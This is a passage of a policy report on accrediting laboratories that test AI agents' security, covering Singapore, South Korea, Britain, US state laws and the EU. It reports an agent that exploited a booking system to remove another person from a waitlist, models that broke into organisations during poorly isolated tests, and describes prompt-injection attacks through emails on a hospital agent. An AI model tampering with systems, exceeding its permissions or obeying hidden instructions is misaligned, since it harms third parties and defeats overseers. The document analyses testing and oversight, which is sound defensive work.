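Singapore's AI Tester Accreditation Programme (AI TAP) already has accredited firms. The AI Verify Foundation runs the programme and is a not-for-profit subsidiary of the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the government agency that regulates communications and media.

The minister for digital development, Josephine Teo, announced the programme on 18 May 2026. It was meant to open by the end of September, according to The Straits Times' *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026). IMDA's chief executive, Ng Cher Pong, named the first five firms on 14 October. AsiaOne's *No single safeguard is sufficient* (2026) lists them as AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan.

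All five had expressed interest by May, as had Advai and Ernst & Young. AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange, ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026) adds Asenion to the list. These three may not have applied yet, so their absence from the first batch doesn't mean that they failed.

AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme*, which dates from before the launch, sets out what a firm has to show:

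- For technical competence, the foundation checks the specific testing services the firm claims to offer against published guidelines.
- For good standing, the firm needs a relevant track record and a commitment to do business in Singapore.
- The firm must also be financially sustainable and have enough capacity to do the work.
- Its declared business must match what it can actually do.

Accreditation lasts 12 months, after which the firm has to apply for renewal.

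The foundation charges nothing for the application or the accreditation, so it loses no income by refusing a firm. This avoids one of the main worries about accreditation bodies that compete for customers. But the foundation also wants to build up a supply of testers, and it promises to introduce accredited firms to organisations that need them. This role in promoting the industry may make it reluctant to reject firms.

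Checking each firm's technical skill for each service it claims is a good rule. A firm that is good at catching a chatbot's false statements gets no credit for tests it hasn't shown it can do. The rule resembles a scope of accreditation, and Ng stressed that a firm's accreditation doesn't mean it can test every type of AI system.

### Whether the Singaporean accreditation covers agents

The launch announcements don't give the five firms' individual scopes of accreditation, which would show whether any of them is accredited to test the security of AI agents. The other evidence is mixed.

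The programme description refers to generative AI applications and gives IMDA's January 2026 starter kit for applications built on large language models as an example guideline. That kit sets out five key risks, the tests for each and how to interpret the results. It is for applications such as chatbots, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore launches new tool kit to help firms test AI agents*. IMDA launched a separate kit for agents on 14 October, the same day it named the five firms, so the foundation can hardly have assessed them against the published version.

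However, the January kit is only an example, and the foundation could have used other guidelines. The programme also builds on the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, which pairs companies that use AI with specialist testers. IMDA said in July 2025 that it would extend the sandbox to cover agents and vulnerability to prompt injection, as Siew reported in *Singapore expands AI assurance pilot to test AI agents, detect prompt injections* (2025). The five firms may therefore have relevant experience. The Straits Times listed hiding malicious prompts in uploaded files or web pages, a slightly different form of the hospital's problem, among the tests such firms commonly do. But it was describing the industry in general, which doesn't show that any firm is accredited to do these tests.

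The new kit for agents is better suited to the hospital's question. Its four steps are identifying the risks, designing tests, analysing the results and logs, and continuing to monitor and retest the agent. The tester checks which tools the agent used, what information it accessed, whether it stayed within its permissions and whether the safeguards worked.

One of Ng's examples shows why an agent's steps matter as well as the outcome. Somebody in Australia asked an agent to book a gym class, and the agent found a weakness in the booking system and removed another person from the waiting list. A tester who checked only the result would probably have recorded a success, because the customer wanted a place in the class. The tester would have to read the log to discover the tampering. The hospital could miss a similar fault if its testers checked only whether patients got their appointments.

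The kit is guidance that will change as users send in feedback, and The Straits Times calls it a practical starting point. A laboratory that based an accredited test on it would still have to choose the attacks, define success and validate the result.

### What AI TAP leaves to the buyer

The foundation tells buyers that an accredited firm's assessment covers a defined set of risks at one point in time. The assessment does not cover later changes to the system, new kinds of risk, differences in how a customer deploys the system, or risks from integration with third-party systems. The buyer is still responsible for deciding whether to accept the remaining risk.

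The exclusion of integration risks matters most for agents, because a chatbot with no tools has few connections to other systems. The hospital's agent is useful because it can reach the mail server and the patient database, which other companies probably supply. The attack the hospital worries about starts in one of these systems and does its damage in the other. Read literally, the exclusion would remove most of that risk from the assessment.

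The foundation may only mean that a test can't cover connections the tester never saw, which would be reasonable. Alex Leung, co-founder of Vulcan, one of the five accredited firms, told The Straits Times in May that running open-source data or generic jailbreak prompts against a customer's system "is not enough". He said that testing has to fit the particular application, including its connected tools and data flows. Leung sells such tests, but CAISI's results with AgentDojo support his view. A hospital that hired Vulcan should have the contract specify that the test covers connections to the hospital's own systems.

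AI TAP also appears not to use the international accreditation system, as its published criteria don't mention ISO/IEC 17025 or peer evaluation. The AI Verify Foundation, which sets those criteria, is separate from Singapore's national accreditation body, the Singapore Accreditation Council. The Council's AI programme is for certifiers of management systems under ISO/IEC 42001.

The two systems might eventually connect through ISO/IEC 42119-8, Singapore's proposed standard on benchmarking and red teaming generative AI. IMDA and EnterpriseSG say it builds on the January starter kit and the sandbox. If ISO and IEC publish it, firms that learned to follow the Singaporean guidelines would have a head start on an international method, and an accreditation body could add that method to a laboratory's scope.

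### South Korean accreditation for another kind of AI test

South Korea's national accreditation body, KOLAS, belongs to the international arrangement and accredits laboratories under ISO/IEC 17025, some of them for ISO/IEC TS 4213. TS 4213 covers how to measure how well a model classifies data, not how well it resists an attack. A Korean laboratory could therefore truthfully describe itself as accredited to test AI even though that accreditation doesn't cover security.

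Suppose the hospital's agent first sorts each email as an appointment request, a complaint or something else. A laboratory could give it 1,000 labelled emails and find that it sorted 970 correctly, an accuracy of 97%. The agent could score 100% on this test and still delete an allergy from a patient's record when an email told it to, because the test doesn't measure what the agent does after sorting.

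Such an accreditation could be of some use for one part of an agent's defences. A filter that labels each email as malicious or harmless is a classifier, so in principle a laboratory could test it by the same kind of method. Suppose that 20 of the 1,000 emails contain hidden instructions, and the filter flags 19 of those along with 49 harmless emails. The usual measures are:

- Recall, the share of malicious emails that the filter catches: 19 / 20 = 95%
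- Precision, the share of flagged emails that are malicious: 19 / 68 ≈ 28%
- Accuracy, the share of all emails that the filter labels correctly: (19 + 931) / 1,000 = 95%

Accuracy is a poor measure because a filter that never flagged anything would score 98%. Recall is more useful, but even 95% recall is weak evidence of how safe the agent is. If the one email the filter misses is the one that works 24% of the time, the filter won't stop an attacker who knows about that email. Testing on a fixed set of labelled emails also doesn't measure whether an attacker could rewrite an email until the filter accepts it.

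The Telecommunications Technology Association, a South Korean standards and testing organisation, offers a security testing service for AI. This is closer to what the hospital needs, but the association may offer the service without being accredited for it. Its accreditation schedule from KOLAS would show whether its accreditation covers AI security tests.

### Common Criteria laboratories

Common Criteria laboratories already have much of the accreditation that testing an agent would require. But a laboratory that attacked the hospital's agent with emails the laboratory had written would be working outside the scope of its Common Criteria accreditation.

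NVLAP's scope includes the checks in NIAP's protection profiles, so new profiles can bring new kinds of product within it. A protection profile for AI agents might therefore fairly quickly allow several laboratories to test agents under accreditation. But the profile would have to specify the checks in advance. For example, it could require an agent to ask for confirmation before it deletes a record, and a laboratory could check that reliably. It would be much harder to write a check for whether an inventive attacker can persuade the agent to skip the confirmation.

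Laboratory staff may also lack the skills to test agents. An evaluator who has spent ten years on firewalls may never have hijacked a language model. If NVLAP let laboratories test agents simply because NIAP had published a new profile, a laboratory could meet all the formal conditions for accreditation before anyone had checked that its staff could do the work. Requiring a trial evaluation of a real agent, like the trial evaluation each laboratory has to complete for its first accreditation, would be a sensible safeguard.

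### AIUC-1 and the Cloud Security Alliance

AIUC-1 was written for AI agents, so it fits the subject better than any ISO standard with accredited laboratories. But Sensiba, which is provisionally accredited to audit against AIUC-1, doesn't name the body that accredited it, so a buyer can't tell whether anyone has evaluated that body.

Sensiba's approval is for auditing, but certification to AIUC-1 also involves an attack test. Attack testing takes different skills, and an auditor's approval isn't evidence that the tester chose good prompts. In ISO's system, a certifier that relies on test results has to consider whether the laboratory is competent. A hospital that receives an AIUC-1 certificate should ask who ran the attacks and what independent checks that organisation has had.

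The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association that publishes security guidance for cloud computing and AI, has a draft scheme for agentic AI. No laboratory can be accredited under the scheme until the alliance finishes it, so it doesn't help buyers now.

### Government institutes and private evaluators

Some of the most experienced testers of AI agents are not known to hold ISO/IEC 17025 accreditation for tests of agent security. Among them, UK AISI and CAISI have attacked agents built on leading models, and METR, SecureBio and Irregular have tested models before release.

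The government institutes have had little reason to seek accreditation. They work for governments that can judge them directly, and the hospital can't simply hire them. Choosing an accreditation body would also be awkward for CAISI, because it and NVLAP are both part of NIST. NVLAP would have to show that NIST had not influenced its decision, or CAISI could apply to a private body such as A2LA.

When an evaluator follows AEF-1, only the evaluator itself vouches for its compliance. Private evaluators mostly work for AI developers, who know enough to judge an evaluator's skill. Accreditation would be more useful to downstream customers, who see only the published result.

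A buyer who required accreditation today would therefore exclude much of the best available expertise. But experience does not guarantee good testing, as the incidents in Irregular's tests showed.

### The result

The table is current as of 14 October 2026, except for the information on CREST, which is from early September. "Not shown" means that the organisation's public statements don't establish the point, though it may still be true.

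| Candidate | Peer-evaluated accreditation body | Laboratory standard | Scope names security tests of agents | Laboratory that holds it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CREST, Security Testing of AI | Not shown | CREST's own standard | Partly: covers memory, tools and orchestration | None known |
| CREST, AI-Enabled Penetration Testing | Not shown | CREST's own standard | No: covers testers' use of AI | Ten firms, for other work |
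| Singapore's AI TAP | Not shown | The programme's own criteria | Not shown | Five firms, scopes not shown |
| South Korean laboratories with TS 4213 | Yes | ISO/IEC 17025 | No: covers classification | Yes, for other work |
| Common Criteria laboratories | Yes | ISO/IEC 17025 | No: covers Common Criteria evaluations | Yes, for other work |
| AIUC-1 auditors | Not shown | An audit standard for agents | Partly: covers audits of agents | Sensiba, provisionally |
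| Cloud Security Alliance's agentic scheme | Not shown | Still in draft | Still in draft | None |
| Government institutes and private evaluators | None known | None known | None known | None known |

The candidates with recognised accreditation hold it for tests other than those of agent security. The programmes closest to agent security appear, from what they have published, to be outside the international accreditation system. CREST's accreditation has no known holders, and Singapore has five accredited firms but hasn't shown that their accreditation covers agents.

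### Where an unannounced laboratory would appear

Accreditation bodies publish their laboratories' scopes, so a laboratory that meets all four conditions should be listed in one of their directories, and a single such listing could change the answer to yes. The most likely directories are those of UKAS in Britain; A2LA, ANAB and NVLAP in the United States; DAkkS in Germany; Cofrac in France; KOLAS in South Korea; and CNAS in China.

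Searching for "artificial intelligence" would produce some misleading results. These could include certifiers such as BSI, which is accredited to audit AI management systems, and laboratories that measure classification. UKAS also publishes material on AI that is unrelated to testing it. Its *Understanding AI in accredited conformity assessment* (2026) introduces two bulletins for accredited organisations that use AI in their own work, and neither adds any requirements.

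A search could also miss the right laboratory because its schedule is in Korean, Chinese, German or French, or lists an in-house method only by its number. A laboratory with a flexible scope might have an entry as broad as "security testing of software" and keep its own separate list of the attacks on agents, which the searcher would have to ask for.

An entry that clearly covered the hospital's test might look like this invented example:

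| Part of the schedule | Entry |
|---|---|
| Item tested | AI agents that read outside material and act through tools |
| Type of test | Resistance to instructions hidden in emails, files and web pages |
| Results reported | Success rate per attempt, and share of attacks that work at least once in 50 attempts |
| Method | In-house method, version 3, with a flexible scope for new attacks |
| Location | The laboratory's isolated test network |

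Until such an entry appears, the hospital can get some assurance by asking for documents. It could ask any of the five Singaporean firms for the scope the AI Verify Foundation approved, and check whether that scope includes agents and hidden instructions. It could ask a CREST firm which of the two AI accreditations it holds. In either case, it should also ask to see a report on an earlier agent test, with the customer's name removed. A report that gives an overall success rate without breaking it down by attack would be a reason to look for another firm.

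## Who should accredit AI security testers, and whether to begin now

No laboratory appears to hold the accreditation the hospital needs, so someone would have to create it. The case for starting now depends on three claims: that buyers cannot judge testers themselves, that accreditation would help them tell good testers from bad, and that there are enough agreed methods to assess a laboratory against. There are reasonable objections to each, and the claim about methods is the weakest.

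### Whether buyers can judge testers

Some buyers can judge a laboratory's work themselves. A bank with a large security team, or any major AI developer, could read the laboratory's attack logs and see whether the attempts were serious. If all customers were like these, accreditation would mostly add paperwork. Reputation might also drive out poor laboratories, since customers should eventually leave one whose clean reports keep turning out to be wrong.

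But reputation works only if customers find out about security failures. If a malicious email gets an AI system to delete a penicillin allergy from a patient's record, the hospital may mistake it for a clerical error. Two of the organisations that Anthropic's models broke into during badly isolated tests in 2026 hadn't noticed until Anthropic told them.

Some invented figures show how much the hospital loses by not knowing how good its tester is. Suppose 40% of agents like the hospital's have a serious weakness. A good laboratory finds it 90% of the time and a weak laboratory 30% of the time. If the laboratory reports that it found nothing, the chance that the agent still has the weakness is:

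- Good laboratory: (0.4 × 0.1) / (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1) ≈ 6%
- Weak laboratory: (0.4 × 0.7) / (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.7) ≈ 32%

The two reports could be identical, word for word. One leaves the hospital with five times the risk of the other.

The British government reached a similar view of the wider market for AI assurance, which includes audits of bias and governance as well as security tests, in its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025). It reported that 524 companies were active in this market in Britain, but that the quality of what they sold was unclear. It also cited a World Privacy Forum report that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use measures that could cause harm. This figure is only indirect evidence about security laboratories, because those tools are not attack tests.

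### Whether accreditation would tell good testers from bad

No known study compares accredited and unaccredited security laboratories on the same product. The voting-machine cases suggest that assessors can catch a laboratory with no proper test methods. EUCLEAK suggests that they would miss a gap in a test method that every laboratory uses. A realistic accreditation scheme would therefore pass most good laboratories and some weak ones.

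Suppose half of all laboratories are good, and the accreditation body passes 90% of the good ones and 40% of the weak ones. About 69% of accredited laboratories are then good. If an accredited laboratory gives the agent a clean report, there is a 16% chance that the agent has the weakness anyway, compared with 21% if the hospital had picked a laboratory at random.

That is a modest improvement, and misplaced trust in accreditation can easily cancel it. A hospital that assumes every accredited laboratory is good will believe the risk is 6%. If it then lets the agent edit records without asking a person to confirm, which it would never have done after a report it distrusted, accreditation will have made patients less safe.

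The best response is to make the assessment harder to pass. If the accreditation body accredited only 10% of weak laboratories, the risk after a clean report would fall to about 10%. Reviewing a laboratory's documents probably won't make the assessment that strict, but requiring its team to find weaknesses planted in a test agent might.

Without an accreditation to look for, buyers would probably rely on whatever the seller offers, such as an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, which doesn't require any attack on the agent. Overreliance on accreditation is a reason to print its limits on the first page of every report, but a weak reason to have no accreditation.

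### Whether assessors have enough to check against

No standard method exists for testing agents against prompt injection, and the ISO/IEC standard on red teaming isn't due until December 2027. The UK government warns that certifiers who approve assurance processes before experts agree on them risk "inferring consensus where it does not exist".

An early standard could also keep a weak method in use. If an accreditation body had approved the attacks supplied with AgentDojo in 2024, laboratories would have kept reporting low success rates for an agent that CAISI's newer attacks could usually hijack. Developers would have trained their agents to resist the approved attacks. Because customers would have asked for the accredited test, laboratories would have had little reason to pay for better attacks.

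Brundage and colleagues describe two causes of this problem. Standards usually take years to update, while AI capabilities change within months. And once a measure becomes a target, people work to improve the measure instead of what it stands for (Goodhart's law). They also warn that loose standards let developers shop for a favourable opinion and let auditors cut corners. They propose fixing the general goals of an audit and letting the practices change.

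Under ISO/IEC 17025, a laboratory can already use its own method if it validates it. An accreditation body could start with the parts of an agent test that go out of date slowly. Without waiting for agreement on which test emails to send, it could check today whether a laboratory isolates its test environment, scores runs consistently, counts repeated attempts honestly, keeps its drafts and refuses fees that depend on the result.

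The choice of attacks would remain the difficult part to assess, because no assessor can check that a laboratory's tests include everything a skilled attacker would try. An accreditation granted now should therefore cover only a fixed set of attacks or the procedure a laboratory follows in an open-ended search.

### The cost of starting and the cost of waiting

A large audit firm can spread the cost of an assessment over far more customers than a security firm with six employees can. The UK government cites a 2021 survey on the Common Criteria, in which certifying a product took six months to a year on average and many firms opted out because of the cost. That survey was about products, but a long and expensive assessment would deter small laboratories in the same way.

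Even a simple register can be expensive. California's Government Operations Agency expected the 2025 draft of a bill on AI auditors to cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025). If 50 auditors had split that cost equally, each would have paid $100,000 to $200,000 a year. The law California later passed differs from that draft, so its fees may be much lower.

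The tests themselves may cost more than the assessment. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and METR investigated. OpenAI gave METR free access to one of its models, and METR used about $400,000 worth of it, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article that the office of State Senator Jerry McNerney reposted. The model came from the same family as one that took part in the attack.

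An accreditation rule on free access to developers' models would be hard to write. A ban would mean only rich laboratories could do large investigations of expensive models, but if the rule ignored free access, a laboratory could depend on the developer for its most expensive resource and still call itself independent because it took no fee. A sensible rule would require the laboratory to publish the value of any free access and to show that the developer couldn't withdraw it partway through an investigation, though money from a central fund would be better still.

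Small laboratories could also apply for narrow scopes. A team of four that only tests agents against hidden instructions shouldn't need the procedures of a firm that also tests firewalls and payment terminals. Brundage and colleagues would let people without accreditation work on audits in limited roles, such as technical analysis. An accredited firm could then bring in a talented attacker who doesn't want to run a laboratory.

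Waiting has drawbacks too, some of which fall on careful testers. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), an auditor argues that a credible audit market protects firms that do the work properly from rivals that charge less because they don't. Auditors have an interest in rules that keep out cheaper competitors, but the Gujarat factories were paying far less than a proper audit cost, which is the kind of market the article warns about.

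Demand for tests is coming before the standards are ready. Illinois will require audits of the largest AI developers from 2028, and companies are already paying for security tests of agents. CREST and Singapore's AI Verify Foundation have decided to start early.

Accreditation bodies have a good case for starting now if they keep the scopes narrow and let them expire after about a year. Expiry limits the damage from a bad early choice. A laboratory that had to show its skills again every year on a current agent couldn't rely for long on attacks that had stopped working.

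### Britain's decision to begin with individuals

In its roadmap of September 2025, the UK government considered three ways to improve the quality of AI assurance and put accreditation of firms behind certification of individuals. The three options were:

- Professional certification or registration, which would show that a person has the right skills and qualifications.
- Process certification, which would put a quality mark on a particular procedure, such as a bias audit or a performance test.
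- Accreditation of assurance firms by UKAS.

The government thought professional certification had the greatest potential in the near term. Certification would help firms show their staff were competent, and would give people a recognised route into a field where employers were struggling to recruit. The government also saw growing demand for it, including a call from BCS, the Chartered Institute for IT, to register AI assurance professionals.

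It judged the market too immature for the other two options. Process certification would be slow and costly, and firms often combine several processes differently for each customer. A certified process would also be hard to change as practice improved.

Accreditation offered credibility and access to foreign markets. But firms provided so many kinds of AI assurance that it would be difficult to write general requirements for all of them, and few standards existed to support accredited work. The government suggested that firms could have their management systems certified in the meantime.

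Variety is a much weaker objection to accrediting security testers than to accrediting AI assurance as a whole. UKAS accredits a laboratory for a stated scope, so it doesn't need one set of requirements that fits both a bias audit and a security test of a hospital's AI agent. It could write requirements for security tests first and leave other kinds of assurance for later. The shortage of standards is a stronger objection, but it also applies to certifying individual testers, because their examiner has to decide what a good test looks like too.

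Certifying individuals first would also do little to reduce commercial pressure on the firms that employ them, as the certified auditors in Gujarat showed. The British plan makes more sense as a way to build the skilled workforce that accredited laboratories would later need.

The accountancy body ICAEW welcomed the government's attention to independence and competence. According to *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models* (ICAEW, 2025), Esther Mallowah, ICAEW's head of technology policy, said that accountants' existing assurance standards, such as ISAE 3000, could apply to AI. She said it was debatable whether they were sufficient. Such standards can guide an auditor in gathering evidence and reporting a conclusion, but not in attacking an AI agent.

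### What the British consortium is doing

The consortium that the government promised would prepare the new profession launched in June 2026, with BCS as its chair. The trade association techUK leads its industry advisory group, which brings in companies that build, buy and use AI. techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) lists three tasks for the first year: a voluntary code of ethics, a framework of skills for different jobs, and a survey of the information that assurance firms need from their clients.

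The survey of information could be the most useful of these for security testing. If it led to standard terms of access, a laboratory could cite them when a developer refused to provide an agent's real tools or filters. The government says it will later look for ways to implement such terms.

None of this will produce a certified tester soon. The first-year tasks run until about the middle of 2027, and only then can the consortium start work on a certification scheme, probably for AI auditors. When the roadmap appeared in September 2025, no organisation with UKAS accreditation was issuing certificates in AI assurance skills. PECB gained accreditation for some in August 2026, but those certificates cover AI management systems, so they wouldn't help the hospital find someone who can hijack an agent.

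The consortium's tasks come from a government policy paper, not from legislation. A new government could therefore drop the plan, or put accreditation of firms first, without asking Parliament. The separate measurement work has firmer support in the short term because the Centre for AI Measurement has a contract until March 2030.

### Which organisation should do it

National accreditation bodies such as UKAS and NVLAP already assess laboratories and undergo peer evaluation. They could add agent tests to a laboratory's scope of accreditation without a new law.

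Accreditation bodies mainly lack people who understand the attacks. NVLAP closed its cryptographic programme to new applicants in 2026 because of a similar shortage, and experts on AI agents may be even harder to find. Accreditation bodies would also need a scheme owner to read laboratories' reports between visits, as NIAP does for the Common Criteria.

Industry bodies can find experts more easily because their members employ them. This probably helps explain why CREST published a standard for testing AI systems before any national accreditation body is known to have done so. The drawback, as with CREST, is that members help write requirements that their own firms may have to meet. They may also hope to keep out a new kind of competitor. An industry body could reduce this concern by giving hospitals, insurers and other customers a majority on the committee that decides on applications. It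 could also ask for outside evaluation under ISO/IEC 17011.

A government licence is the only option that makes it illegal for a laboratory to work without approval. An accreditation body can refuse a certificate to a bad laboratory, but the laboratory can still sell tests to customers who don't ask for one. But licensing is slow. California's ban on unregistered auditors takes effect more than two years after the governor signed the law. Officials also have to judge laboratories' competence themselves, find someone else to do it, or settle for collecting information.

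For the hospital's test, these organisations would work best together. A national accreditation body could assess the laboratory, using experienced attackers from firms like CREST's members as its technical experts. Those experts would have to avoid assessing their own firms' direct competitors. A scheme owner could set the minimum number of attempts and the scoring rules, and read a sample of reports every month.

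Agent security doesn't appear to have a scheme owner like that yet. A health ministry or a large group of hospitals could become one, because it would have the buying power to insist on accredited tests and a reason to care whether the tests were good.

### An overseer modelled on the PCAOB

Brundage and colleagues propose a more powerful body, which they call an "auditor of auditors". Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit corporation that the US Congress created in 2002 after a series of accounting scandals. The PCAOB sets standards for the firms that audit listed companies, inspects their audits and can penalise the firms.

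The AI version would also be a non-profit, so it could pay more than a government agency and compete for scarce experts. A government would approve its standards. The body would accredit and inspect auditors, investigate failures and publish analyses of the market. In serious cases it could fine an auditor, withdraw its accreditation or refer it for prosecution or other enforcement.

Inspections are the part of the overseer's work that would differ most from ordinary accreditation. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a second auditor could repeat an audit with the same access as the first, much like the back-checks in Gujarat. The overseer could also measure whether different auditors reach the same conclusion from the same evidence. For agent tests, it could send laboratories the same recorded runs, as in proficiency testing, and publish how often their conclusions agreed.

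The accreditation programme would have several levels. Individuals would first show a basic knowledge of AI systems, audit methods and ethics, and could then earn endorsements in specialities such as cybersecurity. Organisations could gain accreditation based on their qualified staff and quality management. These criteria are close to those in ISO/IEC 17025, but Brundage and colleagues don't say in detail how an assessor would check a laboratory's attacks.

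AI developers might try to influence such a powerful overseer to keep audits easy, and established auditors might try to influence it to keep out competitors. Brundage and colleagues would therefore give people from outside both industries a large share of the board seats. They would also fund the body from several sources and let several governments appoint and remove board members, so that no single government could control it. Involving several governments would make the body more independent but harder to set up, because they would first have to agree on it.

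They accept that creating a body with legal powers could take time. In the meantime, they want developers, philanthropists, investors and insurers to pay for independent checks on the quality of audits, with public reports at least every three months. This could start without a new law, and it would produce evidence about which audits can be trusted before anyone grants accreditation.

The proposal also covers different work from the hospital's test. It mainly concerns the few companies that develop the most capable models, and an audit would examine a whole company, including its governance and the models it uses internally. An overseer busy with those audits might never look at a small laboratory that tests an appointments agent by sending it malicious emails. National accreditation bodies are better suited to the larger and more varied market for such tests, provided someone also reads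 the reports.

Brundage and colleagues' advice on public purchasing is of more immediate help to the hospital. They suggest that governments could refuse to buy AI for health care or defence unless an auditor with a particular accreditation has examined it. This would quickly create demand for accredited auditors, but a government that imposed the rule today would find no laboratory with a suitable scope of accreditation. They also warn that asking for more than auditors can deliver encourages corner-cutting. A health ministry could avoid this by announcing the requirement two years ahead and applying it first to AI agents that can change patients' records.

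### What the new rules ask of the tester

Several governments have begun to require or encourage outside checks on AI, but their rules differ on what the checkers must prove before they start work.

| Law or agreement | What it asks of the auditor or tester | Accreditation, registration or neither |
|---|---|---|
| California's AB 1405 | Independence, relevant skills and use of recognised standards where they exist | Registration from 2029 |
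| California's SB 813 | Criteria on expertise, methods and independence, which the state must write by 2028 | Neither, but auditors can apply for a state designation |
| Illinois' SB 315 | Demonstrated competence and no financial interest in the developer | Neither |
| EU AI Act | Designation as a notified body, for the systems that need one | Designation, usually with accreditation |
| White House accord | Independence from the company | Neither |

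**California.** The governor approved both Californian laws on 9 September 2026. From 1 January 2029, nobody may sell or carry out a "covered AI audit" in the state without registering, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). An auditor must list any accreditations it holds but doesn't need one. It must also describe its procedures and explain the basis for any claim that they are accurate, reliable or valid. This last rule could be valuable because a laboratory would have to put the evidence for its method in writing, although it may black out trade secrets.

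Registered auditors may not examine their own work or assign someone to audit a subject that person was responsible for at the same company during the previous 12 months. Their reports must mention important gaps in their access. The state can investigate complaints and remove an auditor from the register, but the law doesn't require an official to watch an auditor work before registering it. The state will publish a notice that registration isn't an endorsement.

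The law would probably not apply to the hospital's test. The law covers only audits that assess the controls needed to comply with state law, and the hospital ordered its attack test to find out whether the agent was safe. The same firm might therefore need to register for one job but not the next.

SB 813 comes closer to accreditation. California's Government Operations Agency must write criteria by 1 January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations" with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. Applicants must submit the benchmarks and methods they plan to use (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). The organisations may charge market rates, but their fees can't depend on the results. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending a designation, and must consider conflicts of interest, poor records and lapses in the organisation's cybersecurity.

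An accreditation body would recognise most of that list. The designation's value will depend on the criteria, especially whether the agency tests applicants' skills or only reads their applications. The agency has to consider existing standards, so it could ask for ISO/IEC 17025 accreditation where a suitable scope exists. It must also consult working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies. These engineers will know the subject well, but their employers may prefer lenient auditors.

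Senator Jerry McNerney's office calls the framework voluntary, and no developer has to hire a designated organisation. If someone sues a developer over harm from an AI system, an audit may still help the developer, because it counts as relevant but not conclusive evidence. An earlier version of the bill would have created a separate commission to set both minimum and advanced standards for auditors' assessments, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. That commission would have been more like the overseer that Brundage and colleagues want.

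From 2028, Illinois will require developers that train the largest models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire an independent auditor every year. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as the first such requirement in any US state. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law, which includes following its own published plan for managing catastrophic risks. The auditor may look at security tests, but the audit itself doesn't involve attacking an agent.

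The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires an auditor to have "demonstrated competence" and experience employing or hiring experts in the safety of such models. The bill doesn't say who judges that competence. In practice, the developer will decide first, because it hires the auditor. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the final law keeps this rule, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. The bill's audit rules don't mention the kind of free model access that METR received.

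The auditor also has to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", which exist for financial audits but are still developing for AI. The first audits will be due a year before California's register opens, so a developer could choose an auditor that no public body has examined. However, the developer will have to publish a redacted copy of the report. This will include the auditor's methods and the names of those involved, unless the developer redacts them.

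Under the European Union's AI Act, developers of some high-risk systems need a notified body to assess the system before they can sell it. For most of the high-risk uses the Act lists, developers may do the assessment themselves. As adopted in 2024, the Act requires a body applying for notified status to submit an accreditation certificate if it has one, or otherwise documents proving that it meets the same requirements. Accreditation is therefore the easier route, but it is not required.

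An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for some and 2 August 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review. This gives accreditation bodies more time to prepare. But a notified body judges whether a system meets all the Act's requirements and may rely on someone else's attack tests, so its designation wouldn't by itself show that those tests were good.

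**The White House accord.** Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight on 29 September 2026. Each company promised to have an independent auditor or evaluator check whether its controls, monitoring and detection systems work. A committee of independent board members will receive the auditor's reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

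According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the companies will meet regularly to agree on standards and good practice. The accord doesn't set a testing method, and the government won't appoint the auditors. The companies would therefore write the rules for checks on themselves, with no one outside the group to object if the rules were too easy.

The summary of an article by Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes the accord as having a "giant loophole" and includes the question "Who audits the AI auditors?" Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and would gain if the accord required it, but she is right that the question needs an answer. As the accord stands, a company can keep its promise by hiring any independent firm. At their next meeting, the companies could agree to hire only auditors whose competence an outside body has checked, and to use accredited laboratories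 for security tests once some exist.
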